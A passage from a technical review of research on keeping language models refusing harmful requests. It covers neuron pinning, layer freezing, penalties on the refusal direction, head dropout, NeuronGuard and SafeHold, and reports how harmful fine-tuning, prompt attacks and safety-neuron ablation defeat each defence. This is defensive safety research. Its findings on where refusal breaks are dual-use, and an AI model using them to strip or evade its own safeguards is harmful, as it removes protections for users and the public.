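Their units are single coordinates of the $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ outputs, which they measure at the last token on 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary instructions and 200 MMLU questions. A coordinate must have a higher mean on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones, and the difference must pass a t-test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction that Li and colleagues also used in their search for safety neurons. A further filter excludes coordinates that respond to difficult questions in general:

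$$\rho = \frac{\mu_{\text{MMLU}} - \mu_{\text{ordinary}}}{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{ordinary}}} \le 0.5$$

For instance, if a coordinate averages 1 on ordinary instructions, 5 on harmful prompts and 4 on MMLU questions, $\rho$ is 0.75 and the filter removes it. The method ranks the remaining coordinates by AUC and selects the top 1,000 or 2,500, or twice as many in the largest model. The larger sets contain roughly 0.1 to 0.2% of all coordinates in the two Qwen models.

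The paper presents the statistical test as an advantage over NeST's selection by probe weight. When neurons outnumber prompts, many sets of probe weights fit the data equally well, so a large weight can be an accident of the fit. The criticism is sound, but the correction limits only the share of selected coordinates whose average doesn't truly differ between harmful and ordinary prompts, not the share that has no influence on refusal. The paper also notes that almost every coordinate differs between the two kinds of prompt, so the test can exclude few of them and the selection depends mostly on the ranking by AUC.

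Developers can deploy Tripwire in two ways. One uses a detector, a linear classifier trained on the selected coordinates, and fixes the values of those coordinates only when the detector flags a request, so harmless requests that pass go through the unmodified model. But a canned refusal would stop harmful answers to flagged requests just as well, so this version depends heavily on the detector.

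The other edits the weights permanently. For a selected coordinate with reading vector $w_i$ and bias $b_i$, the edit sets

$$w_i \leftarrow 0, \qquad b_i \leftarrow \bar a_i^{\text{harmful}}$$

The coordinate is then fixed at its average value for harmful prompts, even when the prompt is harmless. The edited model can no longer use these coordinates to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so it must rely on the rest of the network to avoid refusing everything.

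With the larger sets, at most 2.0% of attacks succeeded on average, across four attacks on four Llama and Qwen models. The four competing defences averaged between 2.2% and 12.6%. Scores on MT-Bench, in which a model judge grades answers to ordinary multi-turn questions, fell by 0.5 to 5.3%. Such questions show little about how the model treats harmless requests that look dangerous.

The weight edit is mathematically identical to fixing the same values while the model runs, so the two versions would agree on every flagged request even if the neurons were chosen at random. Their similar results therefore don't support the paper's claim that the defence works because of the neurons selected rather than the method of intervention.

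## Freezing, regularising and spreading safety components

Fine-tuning a model for another purpose can undo a developer's work to strengthen refusal, even when the training examples are harmless. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, fine-tuned three chat models on reasoning problems and everyday dialogue. The models answered 6% to 19% of a mixture of plain and disguised harmful requests before fine-tuning, and 61% to 71% afterwards.

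The loss in ordinary fine-tuning doesn't include refusal. If $S$ is a refusal score and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss on the new task, one training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the score by approximately

$$\Delta S \approx -\eta\,\big(\nabla_\theta S\big)^{\top}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

The step weakens refusal whenever the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, and no other term pushes the score back. This may happen often, because nearly every answer in a typical training set does what the prompt asks. Du and colleagues recomputed the refusal direction during training and found that it turned steadily away from the original. It turned fastest during the first pass through the data, and it drifted strongly in the deeper layers of all three models.

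The damaged models can often still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but so can base models that never learned to refuse. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured an AUC of 0.91 to 0.94 for probes making this distinction on base models and 0.95 to 0.98 on the aligned versions.

### Finding where refusal can be restored

If a researcher knows which part of a model the damage affects, protecting that part is a natural defence to try. Lee and colleagues tested this on six chat models from the Llama, OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Yi families. They fine-tuned each model on up to 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. With 100 examples, refusal rates fell from over 90% to at most 6%.

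To locate the damage, they ran the original and damaged models on the same text. At a single layer, they replaced the damaged model's whole hidden state with the original's, for the prompt and every generated token. They repeated this at other layers. If refusal returns, the layers above the patch can still produce a refusal from an undamaged input, even though training has changed them too.

Refusal returned abruptly as the patch moved to later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching at layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of requests, while patching at layer 15 restored it on 77 to 91%. Lee and colleagues define the transition depth as the first measured layer where refusal reaches half the level achieved by patching the last layer. Patching in a hidden state from a harmless prompt had almost no effect, so the recovery depends on what the original model computed about the harmful request.

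One possible defence is to freeze every layer up to the transition depth and let fine-tuning change only the rest. A company that runs a fine-tuning service could enforce this. In Llama-3.1-8B, this froze the first 18 of 32 layers. When Lee and colleagues repeated the training on 100 harmful examples with those layers frozen, the refusal rate still fell to 3% or less in all six models.

Given the same text, the frozen layers computed the same activations as before. Any head or neuron in them that detected harm or wrote along the refusal direction still did so, but training had changed the later layers so that the model answered anyway.

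Lee and colleagues counted refusals by matching phrases. The results were less bad when measured with the classifier Llama Guard 3. The table shows the share of answers it classified as unsafe after training on 100 harmful examples, as a range over three training runs. The last column is a control in which the same number of layers was frozen at the other end of the network.

| Model | Layers frozen | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, early layers frozen | Unsafe, late layers frozen |
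|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

Freezing the early layers raised the share of answers that contained no refusal phrase but were safe from 7% to 30%. Two thirds of these answers included a legal or ethical warning, and a typical one repeated the request and added that it was illegal. Counting refusal phrases therefore makes freezing look useless, even though it reduced harmful help in some models. Most of the models still gave harmful answers more than half the time.

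Other ways of choosing what to freeze did no better. Lee and colleagues also tested SPPFT, a 2025 defence that freezes a band of middle layers, on the four models for which its developers had published bands. Refusal rates ended between 0% and 19%, no better than after freezing an equally wide band elsewhere. SPPFT's original evaluation used ordinary instructions and data containing a hidden trigger, not openly harmful examples. Wei and colleagues had already found in 2024 that freezing the individual weights most important for safety did not stop harmful fine-tuning.

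### Damage above the frozen layers

To see how the restricted training had removed refusal, Lee and colleagues repeated the patching sweep on Llama-3.1-8B with different numbers of layers frozen. The model's layers are numbered from 0 to 31.

| Layers frozen | Transition depth in three training runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| First 6 | 15, 15, 15 |
| First 12 | 18, 15, 18 |
| First 18 | 28, 27, 27 |
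| First 24 | 29, 30, at least 29 |
| First 28 | 30, at least 30, above 30 |

Freezing six layers had no effect, because training could still alter the layers it had altered before. Once the frozen layers included the original transition, the damage appeared in higher layers. Some upward movement is inevitable, since a frozen layer cannot be damaged, but in Llama the transition moved to about ten layers above the last frozen layer. In the other five models, it was between two and nine layers above.

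Patching in the opposite direction supports this. When the researchers copied hidden states from the restricted model into the original at layer 28, refusal fell from at least 93% to zero. Copying states from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left refusal at 78 to 85%. As the researchers froze more layers, the total change to the model's weights fell to 0.55 times its size in unrestricted training, but the average change to each matrix that was still trainable rose to 1.57 times.

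With every layer except the last frozen, four of the six models still lost nearly all their stock refusals, although one of them, Qwen2.5-14B, gave almost no harmful answers. The other two kept refusing more often: OLMo-2-7B refused 66 to 73% of requests, and OLMo-2-13B refused 90 to 96%. A control that froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network preserved less refusal in both OLMo models, so the position of the frozen layers mattered as well as their number. The full sweep covers only one model, and all the harmful examples came from one dataset.

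Subtracting the two strongest directions of the weight change caused by fine-tuning restored the refusal rate to at least 76% in four models after short training runs. This repair worked less well in Llama-3.1-8B after longer training, and it failed against an attacker who knew about it.

### Accidental contamination

Lee and colleagues recommend freezing for one group, customers whose data accidentally contain a few harmful examples. With five harmful examples in the data, Llama-3.1-8B refused 91 to 96% of harmful requests when its early layers were frozen, 16 to 24% when its late layers were frozen, and at most 5% when nothing was frozen.

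Another experiment mixed harmful examples into a legitimate task, with 100 training examples in each mixture. At 5% harmful, freezing kept refusal between 74% and 92%, and the model still learned most of the task. At 15% harmful, refusal fell to between 8% and 14%. Freezing therefore doesn't protect against anyone who can choose the proportion. Because every mixture had 100 examples, the experiment can't show whether the proportion or the number of harmful examples matters. A customer with 10,000 examples, 5% of them harmful, would be training on 500 harmful examples, far more than in any condition in the study.

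### Penalising drift along the refusal direction

Regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss, so that the model can still change but some changes cost more than others. Du and colleagues penalise movement along the refusal direction. Before training, they record the projection of the hidden state onto each layer's refusal direction $\hat r^{(l)}$ at every token $j$ of the training answers. During training, they minimise

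$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{l}\sum_{j}\left|\,\hat r^{(l)\top}\big(x_j^{(l)} - x_{j,0}^{(l)}\big)\right|$$

where $x_{j,0}^{(l)}$ is the hidden state in the original model. The penalty, which they call a projection constraint, covers all layers. If a projection falls from 5 to 3, it adds $2\alpha$ to the loss, while movement at right angles to the refusal direction costs nothing.

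A small $\alpha$ throughout training gave limited protection, and a large one interfered with the task. Since most of the drift happens early, the researchers also tried a strong penalty for the first part of training, followed by ordinary fine-tuning. A third version added 1,000 safety examples, because the researchers expected the penalty to hold the direction more firmly if it acted on these as well as on harmless text. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over two sets of plain requests and four kinds of disguised ones.

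| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Weak penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong penalty early | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Strong penalty early, with safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

Accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within one point of ordinary fine-tuning in every case. These success rates come from phrase matching, but harm grades from GPT-4o followed the same pattern. In Llama-2, safety examples without the penalty gave a success rate of 35.3%, so the penalty contributed to the result.

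The early penalty also helped when the researchers mixed 100 harmful examples into Llama-2's training data. It cut the attack success rate from 67.1% to 39.8%, and to 15.2% when they also added safety examples. With SPPFT, the layer-freezing method, the rate was 76.2%, which is worse than with no defence.

The penalty reduced both the drift and the loss of refusal, which is consistent with drift causing the loss. But any penalty on hidden states limits how far the model can change overall. Penalising movement along a random direction to the same extent would show whether the refusal direction itself matters. The main tests also don't measure over-refusal, which could rise if the constraint made the model more cautious.

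### A penalty for reasoning data

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, applied a similar penalty to models trained on harmless chains of thought. They built their direction differently. For each of 520 harmful prompts, they recorded the original model's hidden state after a refusal and after a compliant answer, and averaged the differences. Since the prompt is the same in each pair, this safety direction $\hat S$ reflects refusing versus complying, whereas the usual refusal direction also reflects the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. They define displacement at layer $l$ and the training loss as

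$$d_l = \big(h_l - h_{l,0}\big)^{\top}\hat S_l, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M} d_l^{\,2}$$

where $h_{l,0}$ is the original hidden state and $M$ a chosen set of layers. To choose $M$, they compared how much fine-tuning had changed each layer's representations of harmful prompts and of harmless ones, and selected the layers where the ratio peaked. Probes at these layers suggested that the models still recognised harm but no longer turned it into refusal. In both models, accuracy at identifying harmful prompts stayed around 0.98, while a probe for whether the model would refuse did no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

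In Qwen2.5-7B, penalising five of the 28 layers was enough to recover safety. In Qwen2.5-3B, penalising seven of 36 layers brought the displacement in those layers close to zero, but safety didn't recover, because the displacement persisted in later layers. As with freezing, training could still alter the parts of the network that weren't constrained. Zhu and colleagues then extended the penalty to 14 layers, and safety recovered.

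| Measure | 3B: original | 3B: fine-tuned | 3B: with penalty | 7B: original | 7B: fine-tuned | 7B: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, HEx-PHI | 10.0% | 20.3% | 10.0% | 13.3% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Safety knowledge, SafetyBench | 69.1% | 57.9% | 69.6% | 79.5% | 76.5% | 79.4% |
| Science questions, GPQA | 29.7% | 28.6% | 25.9% | 33.3% | 35.7% | 31.3% |

The penalty restored safety on both measures but lowered GPQA scores by a few points. On competition mathematics, results with the penalty were mostly within the variation between runs. Fine-tuning had brought few clear gains in reasoning, so these models are a weak test of whether the penalty preserves such gains. In the 7B model, most of the harmful answers had come from extended reasoning, which the penalty made less common. Some of the recovery in safety may therefore come from the model not adopting the style that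 the training data were meant to teach.

Training on harmless reasoning data does not always weaken refusal. Zhu and colleagues found that only these two models became less safe while keeping their reasoning ability. They did not see this combination in Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B, or when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on a different mathematics dataset.

### Penalising a representation or a list of components

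Both penalties act on the residual stream, so neither needs a ranking of heads or neurons. A penalty on chosen components would instead limit how far their weights move, for example by adding

$$\lambda \sum_{c\in C}\lVert\theta_c - \theta_{c,0}\rVert^2$$

where $C$ is the list of components and $\theta_{c,0}$ their original weights. Freezing is the extreme case, in which $\lambda$ is so large that the weights cannot move at all.

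Representation penalties and component penalties allow different changes. Suppose two heads contribute 4 and 1 to the projection onto the refusal direction. If training changes the contributions to 1 and 4, the total is still 5 and the representation penalty is zero, although refusal now depends mainly on the other head. If both heads are on the list and keep their weights, but an unlisted neuron starts to contribute −5, the total falls to zero. The component penalty is still zero, but the representation penalty would be large.

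A representation penalty therefore covers components that a ranking missed, as long as they write before the layer where the penalty applies. It can't ensure that later layers still respond to the signal, which is one reason to apply it at many depths. It also depends on the chosen direction. If refusal uses several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, training could weaken refusal along a direction that the penalty ignores.

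### Dropping heads during safety training

Instead of protecting the components that carry refusal, a developer can train more of them to carry it. The researchers behind *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* did this with head-level dropout. For each harmful training prompt, they switch off a random half of the heads in every layer and train the model to give its usual safe response with the rest. In symbols, each head's output $o_h$ becomes

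$$\tilde o_h = \frac{m_h}{1-\beta}\,o_h, \qquad m_h \in \{0,1\}, \quad P(m_h=1) = 1-\beta$$

with $\beta = 0.5$. Dividing by $1-\beta$ keeps the average output unchanged. No head is indispensable during training, because each one is missing half of the time. On harmless prompts all heads stay on, and the model learns to reproduce its own earlier answers, which helps it keep its general abilities.

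The researchers trained the same four Llama and Qwen models on 256 harmful instructions, along with harmless ones. Before training, harmful answers rose steeply as the researchers removed the heads that RDSHA ranked highest. After training, they rose much more gradually. RDSHA ranks the heads again for each prompt, so an outdated ranking does not by itself explain the improvement. Training removed about 512 of Llama-2's 1,024 heads at a time, chosen at random, whereas the test removed at most the 200 that RDSHA ranked highest.

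The models also became harder to attack through prompts. Before training, four kinds of automated attack produced harmful answers 38 to 100% of the time. After training, the rate was at most 2% in three of the models, but it still reached 21% in Qwen2 for one attack. Scores on seven ability tests fell by at most 2.5 points. On OR-Bench-Hard, refusal of harmless prompts rose by two points in Llama-2 and fell slightly in the others. The main results do not include the same safety training without dropout, so some of the resistance to prompt attacks may come from the extra training alone.

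### NeuronGuard

Many of the heads that random dropout disables have little to do with refusal. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) instead suppresses the neurons that currently matter most and updates the selection during training. It treats each coordinate of a layer's activation vector as a neuron, which is broader than the definition of an MLP neuron used here.

Every 200 steps, a linear classifier in each layer learns to separate harmful from harmless prompts, and the 5% of coordinates with the largest positive weights form the new selection. The safety loss then combines three terms:

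$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}^{\text{ablated}} + D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{ablated}}\,\|\,p\big)$$

The first objective trains the intact model to refuse harmful requests, and the second trains it to refuse with the selected neurons set to zero. The third keeps the two versions' predictions close. When other neurons take over refusing, the next classifier should select them, and the training will then suppress them too.

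The model learns an ordinary task at the same time, and the two objectives often conflict. If the task gradient and the safety gradient have a negative inner product, the method picks one at random as $g_1$ and removes the part that opposes the other:

$$\hat g_1 = g_1 - \frac{g_1^{\top}g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\,g_2$$

The update then uses $\hat g_1 + g_2$. This protects only the objective whose gradient is left uncorrected, although Gao and colleagues say it ensures that neither objective opposes the other. With $g_1 = (1,0)$ and $g_2 = (-1,1)$, the corrected gradient is $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the sum is $(-0.5, 1.5)$, which still has a negative inner product with $g_1$, so the step makes the first objective slightly worse. Choosing at random which gradient to correct spreads this harm over both objectives.

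The next table shows the share of harmful answers from models trained on a sentiment classification task, after an attack that disables safety neurons. SafeNeuron, an earlier defence, freezes a fixed set of safety neurons during preference training so that other neurons have to learn to refuse.

| Model | No defence | SafeNeuron | NeuronGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 22% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 21% | 2% |
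| Falcon3-7B | 81% | 28% | 2% |

NeuronGuard also resisted an attacker who knew how it worked. When the attacker repeatedly searched for and removed safety neurons, Llama gave harmful answers 9% of the time with NeuronGuard and 83% of the time without it.

Updating the selection was important. When Gao and colleagues used SafeNeuron's fixed selection and changed nothing else, harmful answers after the attack rose from 4% to 29%. Updating the selection every 800 steps instead of every 200 raised the rate to 26%. The other comparisons are harder to explain. The rate was 71% after refusal training without any ablation, and 78% with ablation but without the third loss term. Training a model to refuse without its main safety neurons was evidently not enough by itself.

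The paper also offers a proof that the defence lowers an upper bound on the attack's success. The proof assumes that an attacker needs to exploit only one safety neuron and has probability $a$ of exploiting each, so the chance of success with $s$ available neurons is $1-(1-a)^s$. For $a = 0.1$, ten neurons give 65% and twenty give 88%. Under this assumption, having more safety neurons makes an attack easier, which contradicts the method's aim of creating redundancy, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

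Utility fell by one to four points on most tasks, but Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 65% to 58%. Gao and colleagues measured harmful answers and accuracy on the trained tasks, but not over-refusal. This is a significant gap because the safety loss trains the model to give a fixed refusal, without any harmless prompts to balance it.

### Refusal without the original neurons

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) defends code-writing models without selecting any components. Its method, SafeHold, assumes a company controls the fine-tuning but not the customer's data. Alongside each customer example, the model trains on eight fixed harmful prompts. One loss term keeps the model's prediction for the first word of its answer close to the original model's, and another trains it to produce a complete refusal.

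They included the second term because a model that was very likely to open with a refusal could still write harmful content. After harmful fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had a probability above 0.9 of opening with a refusal on 32 of 110 harmful requests, but it wrote harmful content for 22 of those 32. An output-level safety score based on opening tokens would have rated the model safe on these requests.

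SafeHold lowered the average success rate after harmful fine-tuning from 95.1% to 23.1% across five models and three tests of harmful code requests. The defended models refused 2.7% of harmless XSTest prompts and solved about 10 percentage points more programming problems than the undefended ones. Using both loss terms worked better than using either alone in all 15 combinations of model and test.

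Tian and colleagues also tracked neurons associated with safety and found that the defended models still refused, although some of the neurons that harmful fine-tuning had suppressed did not recover. Refusal evidently didn't require all the neurons they had originally identified to be as active as before. In the freezing experiments, by contrast, every neuron in the first 18 layers of Llama-3.1-8B worked as before, but the model stopped refusing.

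A developer who monitored a fixed list of safety neurons could therefore raise a false alarm in the first case and miss the loss of refusal in the second. Because the list describes one version of the model, the developer would need to rank the components again after further fine-tuning, repeat the ablation test and check the model's answers directly.
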